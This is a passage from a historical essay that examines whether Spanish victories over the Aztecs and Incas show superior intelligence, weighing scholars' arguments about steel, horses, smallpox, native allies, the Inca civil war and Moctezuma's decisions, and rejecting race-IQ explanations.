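William Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Mexico* (1843) reached far more readers. Prescott recognized that most of the soldiers who brought down the Mexica were Indians, and wrote that the empire fell to its own subjects, directed by European sagacity and science. The science was accumulated culture that Cortés had inherited. Sagacity was a quality of his own mind, but the evidence for it was largely Spanish chroniclers' accounts of his plans succeeding. Even if Cortés was unusually shrewd, that would not show that Spaniards in general were.

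### Boas on achievement and aptitude

Franz Boas, who did more than anyone to establish anthropology in American universities, argued against judging a people's aptitude by its achievements, first in an 1894 address, *Human Faculty as Determined by Race*, and then in *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911). People around him assumed that Europeans must have the greatest aptitude because European civilisation had achieved the most. Boas replied that achievement depends on circumstances as well as aptitude, so it measures aptitude only among people whose circumstances were alike.

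He then considered how large the European lead was. The peoples of Mexico and Peru had built civilisations similar to the ancient ones of the Old World, some three or four thousand years later. That delay is short compared with the age of humanity. If one people reaches a certain stage after 100,000 years and another after 104,000, the difference is four per cent. Migrations, disasters or a lack of neighbours to learn from could easily account for it, without any difference in intelligence.

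Boas also said that a delay in a race's development would be better evidence about its aptitude if it happened repeatedly in independent cases, while other races repeatedly developed faster. The two Spanish conquests cannot meet this standard because they were far from independent. Pizarro's men had the same kinds of weapons and horses as Cortés's, carried the same diseases and could learn from what had happened in Mexico.

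In 1894 Boas still thought that differences in average brain size might give some races fewer exceptional minds, although he expected the ranges to overlap almost entirely. He did not claim to have proved that all populations have the same average ability, and his objection to using achievement as evidence doesn't depend on whether they do.

### National IQ

Modern hereditarians, who think that genes explain much of the difference in average test scores between populations, at least try to measure intelligence separately from success. Richard Lynn, a psychologist, and Tatu Vanhanen, a political scientist, published average IQs for 185 countries in *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002). Studying modern economies rather than the sixteenth century, they found that these figures correlated strongly with national income and argued that IQ was a major cause of it.

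The astrophysicist Michael Hart applied similar figures to the past in *Understanding Human History* (2007). He argues that cold winters selected for higher intelligence. In his view, the resulting differences explain why some regions led in technology and why northern peoples have conquered southern ones more often than the reverse.

The data are bad. Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 of their 185 countries and estimated the rest from countries they considered similar. Some results came from small or plainly unsuitable samples. The IQ of 59 given for Equatorial Guinea, for example, came from children in a home for the developmentally disabled in Spain. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues systematically reviewed the studies of sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 and found an average IQ of about 82, whereas Lynn had put it below 70. They attributed much of the difference to how Lynn had chosen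 his studies.

Better data would not settle the matter either, because present-day IQ scores are very indirect evidence of how well the Mexica could reason in 1519. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Scores must therefore respond strongly to things like schooling, health and familiarity with tests. A score from present-day Mexico or Peru reflects present-day schools and the effects of three centuries of colonial rule, and many of the people taking the test have Spanish ancestors.

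Hart's theory has another problem in this case. The ancestors of the Mexica and the Incas reached America through Siberia and Alaska during the last ice age. If cold winters made people intelligent, their descendants should have been among the most intelligent peoples on earth.

### Todorov on signs

Tzvetan Todorov made a subtler claim than Morton's in *The Conquest of America* (1982). Townsend (2003) notes in *Burying the White Gods* that Todorov denies any "natural inferiority". He thinks the Spanish were better at handling signs, meaning words, gestures, appearances and anything else that carries a message. In his account, the Spanish concentrated on communication between people and asked what they should do, while the Indians concentrated on communication with the world, through such things as omens, and asked how they could know. This left the Indians, he writes, "inadequate in a situation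 requiring improvisation".

Todorov describes a difference in culture. Two peoples could be equally quick to learn and reason even if one had much more practice at deceiving foreigners. Under the wide definition of intelligence, which counts persuasion, the Spaniards he describes would still count as more intelligent. His claim could therefore support a version of the conquest analogy in which skill at manipulation decides the outcome.

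Townsend's main reply is that his evidence is weak. The scenes of a paralysed Moctezuma come from accounts given a generation or more after the event, and no indigenous account survives from the 1520s or 1530s. The old men who supplied the most famous version in the 1550s had probably been young warriors during the war. They could describe the fighting, but they had not sat in Moctezuma's council, and the advisers who had were dead by then.

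She also cites the historian James Lockhart, who worked on Nahuatl documents from the middle of the century. The people in these documents go about their business, seek advantages for their own towns and interpret the newcomers in familiar terms. Lockhart thinks it very unlikely that the same people had spent the previous twenty-five years in amazement.

Todorov himself observes that the Indians quickly learned Spanish, not the other way round. Much of Cortés's skill with signs was Malinali's, since nearly everything he told the Mexica went through her. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), adds that each side misunderstood the other, and that the Spanish were often confused about what they were told.

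### What a victory is evidence of

Suppose we knew nothing about the Mexica except that they lost. Would their defeat be any evidence that they were less intelligent? It would be some. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In terms of odds:

odds of a gap after the victory = odds before × P(victory, given a gap) / P(victory, given no gap)

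Suppose somebody starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the Spanish were more intelligent in the narrow sense, and that such a gap would have made their victory certain. If steel, smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies gave the Spanish an 80% chance of winning even without the gap, their victory should raise the 10% only to about 12%. If they would have had a 1% chance without the gap, it should raise the 10% to about 92%.

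These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the disagreement is about how likely the Spaniards were to win without much greater intelligence. People who have heard only that a few hundred men beat an empire will naturally think that almost impossible. The more they learn about the other causes of the victory, the weaker it becomes as evidence of anyone's intelligence. Whether the victory shows that the Spaniards were more intelligent is therefore mostly a question for historians, and logic alone cannot settle it.

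The claim that the winners were more intelligent fails as a general rule because it gives contradictory answers. By that rule, the Mexica were more intelligent than the Spanish on the night of 30 June 1520 and less intelligent by August 1521. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no empire and no cities, kept their independence from Spain for more than two centuries, so by the same rule they were more intelligent than the Incas. The Spanish, in turn, were less intelligent than the Romans, who conquered Spain in antiquity, and the Muslims, whose armies overran most of it after 711. Sepúlveda listed Averroes and Avempace among the philosophers he cited to prove the brilliance of Spaniards, but both were Muslims who owed their place in Spanish history to the Muslim conquest.

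### Technical, moral and intellectual

The last chapter of Restall's *Seven Myths* is about what he calls the myth of superiority. Its title, "Apes and Men", comes from Sepúlveda's comparison. Restall attributes the Spanish victories mainly to disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons, and his explanation doesn't require the Spanish to have been more intelligent.

Townsend, writing in the same year, agrees that the Spanish were not more intelligent but thinks some historians have overcorrected. She quotes Felipe Fernández-Armesto, who hoped to discredit the idea that the Spanish won because they were better equipped "technically, morally or intellectually", and questions why anyone should treat these three qualities as one. She finds it unbelievable to deny that the Spanish were better equipped technically, counting printing presses and navigation instruments as well as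 weapons. But she argues that "a people's technology is not necessarily a function of their intelligence". In her view, better equipment did not make the Spanish better people, or cleverer than the people who produced the Mexica's accurate calendar, goldwork, poetry and picture books.

Townsend thinks scholars who sympathise with the Mexica overcorrect because they fear readers will take a technology gap as evidence of an intelligence gap, so they deny both. This has led to some strange claims, such as that with better luck Cuauhtemoc, the last Mexica ruler, might have presided over a modernisation like that of nineteenth-century Japan. Sepúlveda's admirers and opponents can therefore make the same mistake of treating technology as a measure of intelligence. Townsend thinks historians can drop this assumption now that Jared Diamond has traced the technology gap to differences in which crops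 grew where.

She also argues that the Mexica did not make this mistake. In her account, they recognised the technology gap almost at once and responded with "intelligence and savvy", without concluding that the strangers were superior beings. Seeing what the other side has and working out how to respond is intelligence in the narrow sense. But the Mexica could not use it to acquire iron mines and shipyards in the two years before Tenochtitlan fell.

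## What gave the Spanish their advantage?

Historians largely agree on what helped the Spanish but disagree about which causes mattered most. Restall's main causes are disease, native disunity and steel. He argues that the expeditions of Cortés and Pizarro would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing (*Seven Myths*, in a passage reproduced by the blog Far Outliers, 2012). Townsend gives more weight to technology in *Burying the White Gods*. She accepts that Cortés came close to disaster more than once, but thinks that if he had failed, another expedition would soon have succeeded with the same ships, steel and horses. Both could be right, since Restall is talking about particular expeditions and Townsend about the eventual outcome.

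### Steel, horses and guns

The Mexica fought with wooden swords edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass that cuts very well but shatters against steel. Their quilted cotton armour did not stop Spanish crossbow bolts or bullets. Native archers could shoot about six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire a gun, according to Townsend, who draws here on the military historian Ross Hassig. But their arrows rarely got through metal armour. Hassig notes that slingstones killed a few Spaniards and that others died when small wounds became infected.

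EBSCO's *Incan military history* describes the Incas' technology as advanced Bronze Age. Their deadliest projectile weapon was the sling, and at close quarters they relied heavily on clubs. According to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, a club could batter a Spaniard in a steel helmet but rarely killed him, while Inca quilted armour gave no protection against steel. A Spanish soldier could therefore survive several mistakes in a fight, which his opponent often could not.

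Restall quotes another military historian, John Guilmartin, who thinks no single factor explains Spanish success in combat but argues that the other advantages depended on the effectiveness of "hand-held slashing and piercing weapons". When Cortés counted his army on 28 April 1521, shortly before the siege of Tenochtitlan, he had 86 horsemen, 118 men with crossbows or guns, and about 700 foot soldiers with swords and small shields. More than three quarters of his Spaniards were swordsmen, which is consistent with Guilmartin's argument.

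Much of the evidence comes from Spaniards who had reasons to boast. Cortés, for example, told the king that he had fought for weeks in his last campaign before losing a single man. But accounts from the losing side also emphasize Spanish weapons. The Florentine Codex, which indigenous students compiled in the 1550s under a Franciscan friar, describes the invaders' iron swords, lances and helmets at length. The Annals of Tlatelolco, probably from the 1540s, attribute the deaths of war leaders to guns and iron bolts.

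Horses had been extinct in the Americas for about ten thousand years. Cortés took only fifteen inland in 1519, but Townsend thinks that even three could turn a desperate situation into a rout. Riders with long lances could break through massed foot soldiers. They could also surprise a village or market and bring back food, which a small army in hostile country badly needed. In *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7*, Cartwright (2022) describes the cavalry in Peru as "all but invincible" during Manco Inca's sieges of Cuzco, and the Spanish held the city until reinforcements came.

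Horses needed open ground, however. At least twice, native forces ambushed and killed more than forty Spaniards in narrow passes. The Spanish suffered their worst losses in Mexico on the causeways out of Tenochtitlan in June 1520. Townsend puts the dead at 400 to 600 Spaniards, fewer than some other estimates, and at least a thousand of their allies from Tlaxcala, an independent state east of the city.

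Guns mattered less, at least in Peru. Pizarro had about a dozen harquebuses, early firearms that were hard to load and fire. PBS thinks their main effect was to frighten people. Cortés had more firepower, including three large iron guns and fifteen small bronze ones at the siege of Tenochtitlan.

Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa at Cajamarca is poor evidence of how much Spanish weapons mattered. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond presents it as a battle that shows why Europeans won. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, replies that it was an ambush during diplomatic talks, not a battle. Atahualpa came with an unarmed bodyguard and without the veterans of his army, while Pizarro had hidden horsemen in the buildings around the square. Armed riders can massacre an unarmed crowd however good that crowd's army is. The siege of Cuzco, where the Spanish fought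 an Inca army, is a much better test of their weapons.

The Mexica soon used captured lances, but other weapons were harder for them to use. When they captured a cannon, they had no ammunition and did not know how to work it, so they sank it in the lake to keep the Spanish from recovering it. They also made captured crossbowmen shoot at the Spanish or teach Mexica soldiers to do so (the accounts are unclear on which), but the bolts missed.

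The Spanish were no better than the Aztecs at using technology they had not learned. During the siege, Cortés had his carpenters build a catapult. According to the Florentine Codex, its stone fell almost straight down, and the Spaniards argued among themselves. The carpenters had never learned to make a catapult, even though catapults are much older than cannon.

### Ships and printing

Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, and its people depended on canoes and causeways for supplies. During his first stay, Cortés had his shipbuilder start building four brigantines, small sailing vessels, in case he needed to escape. The Mexica burned them in the uprising of 1520, and he had thirteen more built in Tlaxcala. Thousands of Tlaxcalan porters carried these in pieces over the mountains to the lake. With a good wind, the brigantines could sail through a fleet of canoes and sink many of them, and Cortés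 called them the key to the war. They also protected soldiers on the causeways and helped cut off the city's food. The Spanish knew how to build the ships, but they could hardly have got them to the lake without Tlaxcalan labour.

Townsend thinks that ocean-going ships mattered even more, because they kept bringing men, horses and powder. Of the seven that arrived in mid-1520, two carried help for the force that had come to arrest Cortés, four belonged to a separate venture from Jamaica, and only one, sent by his father, was meant to help him. Three more well-stocked ships came early in 1521. The Mexica could defeat the Spaniards who were already there but could not stop more from arriving.

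These arrivals may also have influenced the allies. After the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards during the siege, many of the allies withdrew. Historians usually say the allies returned because the great victory that Mexica priests had promised within eight days had not come. Townsend points out that in Cortés's letter the allies return just after he hears that another ship has brought powder and crossbows. The order of two sentences in a letter is weak evidence, but her explanation is plausible.

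Townsend argues that printing helped the Spanish by spreading news quickly and widely. By 1511 educated Europeans could read Peter Martyr's Latin collection of reports on the New World. In 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell, Albrecht Dürer admired Mexica goldwork and other art at an exhibition in Brussels. The Mexica, meanwhile, did not know what to call the newcomers. Moctezuma had good information about his own region. Painters recorded how many men, horses and boats had landed, and messengers brought constant reports. But when he had priests and sages search their records for information about the strangers, they found nothing.

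Printing affected the fighting only indirectly, by spreading news from the Americas that encouraged more Europeans to go there. Cortés could not have read about the Mexica in any book, so he had to learn about them through interpreters.

### How large was the technology gap?

The technology gap was thousands of years by some measures, such as the delay that Boas estimated. Iron tools and weapons began to spread in the Near East around 1200 BC, while the Incas still used bronze in 1532, about 2,700 years later. But societies do not all develop technologies in the same order. Tenochtitlan was several times the size of any city in Spain, and the Incas built an excellent road network without iron or the wheel.

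Other historians think the gap was not overwhelming, or that people make too much of it. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books on the Spanish conquests. In one, the archaeologist David Carballo finds many parallels between Spain and Mesoamerica in cities, markets, writing and empire building. Another, Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* (2020), plays down technology and describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Covey thinks that dwelling on a few Spaniards defeating tens of thousands of Inca troops perpetuates the values of nineteenth-century writers.

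He is probably right about where the emphasis comes from, but steel and horses may still have decided battles. His gunpowder example is better evidence, because it shows that people who captured someone with the right knowledge could close part of the gap within a few years, though the Mexica had much less time than that.

What the tools could do matters more for the conquest analogy than how many centuries separated the two sides. The tools made a few hundred Spaniards very hard to destroy on open ground, but did not enable them to conquer an empire alone. Even Townsend thinks that without native allies the Spanish would eventually have starved or been crushed by greater numbers.

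### Smallpox in Mexico

The expedition that the governor of Cuba sent to stop Cortés in 1520 helped him instead, because its soldiers joined his army and it brought smallpox to the mainland. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest* (McCaa, 1994) traces the epidemic from the coast in April or May to Tenochtitlan in September or October, where it lasted about sixty days. The Florentine Codex describes people so covered in pustules that they could not turn over in bed. Many starved because everyone who might have fed them was also ill.

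The Mexica had just chosen Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's brother, as their ruler. He had driven the Spanish out of the city and was winning over other towns, but he died of smallpox around the end of November after a reign of eighty days. A new Mexica ruler normally established his authority by raiding subject towns. Cuitláhuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do this before Cortés returned and began to detach those towns one by one.

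Nearly everybody in Spain caught smallpox as a child, so most of the conquistadors had survived it and were immune. Jones, a historian of medicine, complains that the common claim that native Americans had "no immunity" blurs several explanations. They may have lacked protective genes, or only the antibodies that Europeans acquired in childhood, or colonisation may have weakened them through hunger, exhaustion and stress.

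Nursing also made a large difference. McCaa cites an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99. Of 421 infected people who accepted care, 24 died, about 6%. In a settlement half the size that refused care, 163 died, about 74%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests why an epidemic that made nearly everybody ill at once was so deadly, since few people were well enough to nurse the sick.

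The historian Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that the epidemic of 1520 was "a mild attack of smallpox" like those in Europe at the time. He thought later writers had copied the story of a catastrophe from Motolinía, a Franciscan who compared Mexico's sufferings with the ten plagues of Egypt. Brooks also argued that there was no evidence that Cuitláhuac had died of smallpox. McCaa (1995), in *Was the 16th century a demographic catastrophe for Mexico?*, lists other scholars who doubted the epidemic's importance and left it out of their accounts of Mexico's great epidemics.

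McCaa began with some sympathy for Brooks but changed his mind after reading more of the sources. A Spanish judge who had sailed with the expedition reported in August 1520 that smallpox had done great harm on the mainland, some twenty years before Motolinía wrote. Peter Martyr, who died in 1526, recorded that smallpox had killed Cuitláhuac, and Nahuatl annals agree. The annals of one town, Tecamachalco, record smallpox as the event of 1520 and do not mention the war. Motolinía himself wrote that the plagues of Egypt and Mexico were very different. McCaa's argument is stronger, because Brooks's requires the accounts to depend on a single source, and several clearly do not.

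Brooks was right to reject the highest estimate, though. The claim that more than half the people died in most provinces comes from a badly altered copy of Motolinía's work. Motolinía himself wrote that half died in some provinces and slightly fewer in others. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, a conquistador, said that more than a quarter died and that their deaths hastened the end of the war. He was asking the crown to reward him for his part in the siege, so he had little reason to credit smallpox. McCaa thinks that between a tenth and a half of the people died, perhaps near the middle of that range.

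The number of deaths is much less certain than the percentage. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, a medical review, reports 5 to 8 million deaths within six months, or a fifth to a third of a population of 25 million. But estimates of Mexico's population in 1519 range from 4.5 million to 30 million. At the lowest estimate, the same fractions give 0.9 to 1.5 million deaths.

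Another medical review, *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, calls smallpox "the pivotal factor" in Cortés's victory. Townsend doubts this because, as Hassig points out, the disease also struck the native allies on whom the Spanish relied. But even if both sides lost the same share of their people, the losses may have hurt the Mexica more. The Mexica lost the ruler who was organising their resistance. Tlaxcala lost the lord Maxixcatzin, but only after he had won the argument for loyalty to Cortés. When other chiefs died, their towns asked Cortés to choose the successors, which gave him more influence.

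Smallpox probably helped the Spanish a good deal, but it cannot explain how Cortés reached Tenochtitlan in 1519, because it had not yet arrived. The outbreak in the city had also ended months before the siege began.

The much larger population decline over the rest of the century explains even less about the victory. Central Mexico had lost more than half its people by 1600, and perhaps more than three quarters, but severe epidemics in 1545 and 1576 came long after Tenochtitlan fell. McCaa attributes the decline to forced labour, heavy tribute and damage to the land as well as disease. Bunk's *The Empire of All Maladies* reports that Indigenous scholars have long objected to explanations based on disease, because such explanations attribute to chance deaths that invasion and theft caused. This is a fair criticism of accounts of the whole century, but the smallpox of 1520 still gave the Spanish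 a military advantage they had not planned.

### A disputed epidemic and the Inca civil war

Pizarro was lucky in his timing. The Inca emperor Huayna Capac had died of an illness around 1527, and his eldest son died soon afterwards. Two other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, then fought over the empire. According to Arkush's *War, Spectacle, and Politics in the Ancient Andes*, they were at war when Pizarro arrived in 1532, and their armies had hundreds of thousands of foot soldiers and trains of pack llamas.

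Many historians think that smallpox spread south ahead of the Spanish and killed Huayna Capac. In *Why Blame Smallpox?*, McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013) find the evidence for smallpox in Peru before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". It consists mostly of brief remarks in chronicles, few of which clearly say that smallpox killed him. An article from the Interamerican Institute revives an 1894 diagnosis of bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes.

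Geneticists have found smallpox in the Inca world, but they have not settled whether it arrived before Pizarro. Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) announced the first ancient smallpox genomes from the continent. The virus belonged to an extinct lineage between medieval European strains and later ones. The researchers tested the remains of thirteen people from a cemetery in northern Chile and found the virus in two, according to CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that the outbreak could have happened at any time between 1492 and 1631, so the victims may have caught smallpox long after Pizarro arrived.

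Huayna Capac may have died of smallpox, in which case a European disease helped to start the civil war, or of bartonellosis, in which case Pizarro happened to arrive at a good moment. Neither possibility depends on how intelligent the Spanish were.

The Incas were fighting a civil war in 1532, and Pizarro entered it as one more faction, so his 168 men did not have to defeat a united empire. Covey notes that Huascar was the acknowledged ruler and that Atahualpa, a governor in the north, was a rebel whose generals had just captured Huascar. Before the ambush, Pizarro offered to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies. Atahualpa's men then murdered Huascar. After the Spanish executed Atahualpa, Pizarro made an Inca prince the new ruler, choosing one whom the imperial nobility would accept. He also found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca.

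### Tlaxcala and the war against Tenochtitlan

Tlaxcala was an old enemy of the Mexica, but its people fought Cortés before they joined him. Townsend thinks Cortés's attacks on civilians persuaded them to make peace. Cortés wrote to the king that he had burned more than ten villages, including one with over three thousand houses, and that the Tlaxcalans would rather become the king's vassals than see their families killed. A Tlaxcalan warrior's words in a later history support this. Moctezuma offered towns a year's relief from taxes if they stayed loyal, but the offer had little value to people who expected Spanish horsemen to burn their houses before they could benefit from it.

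Stefan Rinke, whose *Conquistadors and Aztecs* Dyck reviews, stresses that groups like the Tlaxcalans and the Totonacs of the coast joined the Spanish to further their own political goals. He sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. This view is typical of New Conquest History, a movement that began in the 1990s and uses documents in Indigenous languages to study the many non-Spaniards who took part. Restall, its best-known member, now thinks even the phrase "native allies" puts the Spanish too much at the centre, because local leaders often made the first approach. At Cempoala, near the coast, for example, the local lord approached Cortés.

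No more than about one besieger in fifty was Spanish, which supports Rinke's view. McCaa quotes a military history that calls Cortés's victory "more political than military". According to that history, Cortés won by gaining tens of thousands of native troops while the deaths of two kings weakened the loyalty of the Mexica's subjects.

Townsend replies that technology made the alliances possible. Towns joined the Spanish because they could not protect their families from mounted soldiers, and stayed because they saw that more ships would come. Cortés claimed that the people of Tenochtitlan would not have feared his allies without the Spanish. He was not a neutral witness, and Tlaxcala had been hostile to the Mexica long before he arrived.

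Still, Tlaxcala had fought the Mexica for decades without taking Tenochtitlan, and the Spanish had failed to hold it in 1520 even with Tlaxcalan help. The coalition that succeeded in 1521 had more Spaniards, a fleet and many more local soldiers, and it faced a city that had just suffered a smallpox epidemic. It is pointless to divide the victory into percentages due to steel and to allies, because the Spanish could not have besieged the city without local soldiers, who might not have united against it without the Spanish.

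### Diamond's explanation

None of this explains why the Spanish had steel, horses and smallpox. Diamond asks why Atahualpa did not sail to Spain and capture King Charles, and he attributes the difference to geography.

He begins with wild plants. The Fertile Crescent had wheat and peas, which were rich in protein and easy to domesticate, and people there were farming by about 8500 BC. Mesoamericans had teosinte, a grass with tiny ears, and needed thousands of years to breed it into productive maize. Farming feeds more people per acre, so villages can grow into states, and some people can work full time as smiths, scribes or soldiers. Societies that started farming first had longer to accumulate inventions.

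Domesticated animals widened the difference. Diamond counts fourteen species of large mammal domesticated before modern times, thirteen from Eurasia and one, the ancestor of the llama and alpaca, from the Americas. Eurasians therefore had horses to ride and oxen to pull ploughs. They also lived in crowded settlements close to their herds, where animal infections could become human diseases. Over the centuries, survivors of these diseases acquired some resistance, which the Spaniards' opponents in the Americas lacked.

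Diamond's last factor is the shape of the continents. Eurasia runs east to west, so crops could spread a long way without much change in climate or day length. In the Americas, crops and animals moving north or south had to cross tropics, deserts and mountains. The llama, for example, never reached Mexico.

Some details have not held up well. Archaeologists have traced domesticated maize back about 9,000 years, so the delay in Mesoamerica was more in developing a productive staple than in starting to grow crops. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* traces smallpox to rodents, probably by way of camels rather than the cattle Diamond had in mind, though camels are domestic animals too. In 2024, Angela Chira, Russell Gray and Carlos Botero tested the argument about the shape of the continents. They found that societies in similar environments tend to share more cultural traits, but that Eurasia's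 environments are not significantly more uniform than those of other continents. This is a problem for that argument, but not for the one about which plants and animals were available.

The theory is also too broad to explain particular conquests. China had the same Eurasian advantages as Spain, so geography on this scale cannot explain why Spaniards, rather than Chinese, arrived in Mexico. It also cannot explain why Tlaxcala hated the Mexica or why the Incas were at war with one another in 1532. Covey adds that Diamond, by making Cajamarca a symbol of Western dominance, repeats a myth that later Europeans built around a hostage-taking.

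Diamond's theory plausibly explains how a large technology gap could arise without an intelligence gap, though it does not show that the two sides were equally intelligent. Diamond also suggests that New Guineans are probably more intelligent than Europeans on average, but he has no better evidence for this than people who claim the opposite.

Finding and keeping allies comes closest of all the causes to requiring intelligence in the narrow sense, because it took judgement and planning. But local leaders were also using the Spanish against their own enemies, so both sides showed intelligence.

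| Cause | Evidence | Does it imply anything about intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Steel weapons and armour | Strong; Spanish and Nahuatl accounts agree | No; the soldiers had inherited the technology |
| Horses | Strong on open ground, weak in passes and on causeways | No; the Americas had no horses to tame |
| Guns and crossbows | Good for Mexico; guns played a minor role in Peru | No; using them took training and supplies |
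| Brigantines and supply ships | Strong; Cortés thought the brigantines decisive, and ships kept bringing men and powder | No gap; building ships took skill, but shipwrights had learned it from others |
| Writing and printing | Indirect; they spread news that encouraged more expeditions | No; Moctezuma gathered information well but had no records of Europe |
| Smallpox in Mexico | Strong that it was severe; the death rate is uncertain | No |
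| An epidemic in Peru before Pizarro | Weak; few chronicles clearly identify the disease | No |
| Native allies | Strong; they made up nearly all of the army at the siege | Shows judgement on both sides, not a gap |
| The Inca civil war | Strong; early Spanish eyewitnesses describe it | No; Pizarro exploited it but did not cause it |

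## How well did Aztec and Inca leaders fight?

Many accounts of the conquests blame the rulers who lost. Moctezuma let Cortés walk into his capital, and Atahualpa went to meet Pizarro with a mostly unarmed escort. If both men were fools, that would help explain the Spanish victories, but it wouldn't be evidence about the Aztecs and Incas in general. Judging the two rulers fairly means considering what each knew when he decided, and holding the Spanish to the same standard, since they made some terrible decisions and survived them.

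### Moctezuma's preparations

Two Spanish expeditions reached the Mexican coast before Cortés, in 1517 and 1518. Townsend points out in *Burying the White Gods* that all the sources agree Moctezuma had the sea watched after the first sighting. Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 03* names the places where he posted lookouts. In the chapter before it, officials on the coast row out to the ships because they want to give Moctezuma a true report. They hand over fine cloaks and bring back glass beads. Nobody in Mexico made glass, and Moctezuma takes the beads for precious stones and puts them under guard.

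When Cortés arrived, Moctezuma sent envoys with gifts. He offered yearly tribute if the Spaniards would turn back, and Townsend thinks he tried at least twice to have them killed on the road. One of the sages Moctezuma consulted warned that the earlier ships had only been scouting a route and that others would follow. His messengers reported on the march in detail. According to the conquistador Bernal Díaz, when the Spaniards reached the capital, Moctezuma asked them to skip their usual sermon because he already knew the arguments from their reports. The codex is unreliable about what happened inside the palace, but Cortés also wrote that he met Moctezuma's messengers in every town.

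### Why he let Cortés in

On 8 November 1519 Cortés crossed a causeway into Tenochtitlan with about 300 Spaniards and a few thousand Tlaxcalans, and nobody tried to stop him. In *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs*, Daniel attributes this to indecision and confusion, and notes that many of Moctezuma's commanders wanted to attack at once.

Townsend argues that Moctezuma had a good reason not to. By November he knew that the Spaniards won battles on open ground. He might have overwhelmed them with numbers, but only with huge losses, in front of neighbouring cities that put up with Mexica arrogance in return for peace and a share in power. If his army could not win quickly outside its own capital, those cities might revolt. Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, gave much the same explanation in 1552, when he wrote that he thought Moctezuma mainly feared an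 uprising among the Otomí, the Tlaxcalans and others.

The farming calendar may also have mattered. Hassig (2016) explains in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* that large armies in the region consisted mostly of farmers, who were free to fight from about December, after the harvest, until April. Cortés arrived a few weeks too early to meet such an army. But Hassig doubts that the timing was decisive, because Tenochtitlan had enough elite warriors all year round to repel such a small force. He concludes that the decision not to do so was at least partly political.

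In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), Restall argues that Moctezuma, who kept a zoo and a botanical garden, was luring the Spaniards in because he wanted them for his collection. The book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books agrees that Moctezuma was luring them in, but doubts that he wanted to collect them, and suggests instead that he was in a political crisis because Tlaxcala had just beaten him in a series of battles. Hassig, however, says Tlaxcala was losing its long war with the Mexica when the Spaniards appeared.

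Townsend's explanation is the most convincing, because it relies on things Moctezuma had good reason to believe. However, it explains only why he didn't fight outside the city. Once the Spaniards were inside the city, which was on an island, he could have removed the bridges and killed them. Townsend suggests he wanted to study them, as they were studying him, and hoped they would eventually leave.

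How bad a mistake this was depends partly on when Cortés took Moctezuma prisoner. Cortés claimed to have done it within a week of reaching the city, and Hassig accepts his date of 14 November 1519. Townsend follows the historian Francis Brooks in dating it to April 1520, when the expedition sent to arrest Cortés landed and he had nothing left to lose. During the five months in which he supposedly ruled Mexico, Cortés sent no word of his success to anyone, although he had men who could build ships. One of his captains recalled that nobody went more than a musket shot from their quarters without permission, which would be odd if the Spaniards ruled the city. Restall finds it suspicious that nothing they wrote there during those months survives.

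The reviewer of Restall's book objects that several witnesses, some of them hostile to Cortés, said that Moctezuma had accepted the Spanish king as his overlord. The objection is fair, but the witnesses were describing a speech, and a courteous speech of welcome, heard through interpreters, could easily have sounded like a surrender. The speech also doesn't show when Moctezuma was arrested. If Townsend is right about the date, his policy worked for five months. The Spaniards depended on him for food, and Cortés learned from him that a rival fleet had landed.

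Even so, the massacre at Cholula in October had given Moctezuma warning. Cortés had gathered the city's leaders in a courtyard and killed the king and hundreds of nobles. Moctezuma's messengers almost certainly reported this, yet a few weeks later he lodged the same men in a palace next to his own. He was sensible to refuse to fight in the open, but letting the Spaniards live within reach of him was a serious misjudgement that lack of information doesn't fully excuse.

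### The story of the white gods

The most famous explanation is that Moctezuma took Cortés for a god. In the usual version, the god Quetzalcoatl had gone east and promised to return in a particular year, and Cortés happened to land that year.

Townsend finds little evidence that anyone seriously believed the Spaniards were gods, and no good evidence that the story of Quetzalcoatl's return existed before the conquest. Cortés was not modest, but he never wrote that people took him for a god. López de Gómara, who had never been to Mexico, was among the first to say so in print. The anthropologist Susan Gillespie examined every sixteenth-century text in which Quetzalcoatl appears and found that the complete story dates from the 1560s, when the friar Bernardino de Sahagún edited the Florentine Codex. Earlier texts contain only pieces of it, and in some the exiled hero is a mortal called Huemac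 or Topiltzin.

The dates are also a problem for the codex's version. Townsend notes that in it people had already taken Juan de Grijalva, who led the 1518 expedition, for Quetzalcoatl, so the belief can't have come from Cortés landing in the right year. She adds that Cholula, the one city where Quetzalcoatl was a leading god, was also the only city to organise an attack on Cortés during his march to the capital. The second point is weaker because Hassig suspects that the Tlaxcalans prompted the massacre at Cholula for their own reasons, and the only evidence he gives for a Cholulan plot is Cortés's word.

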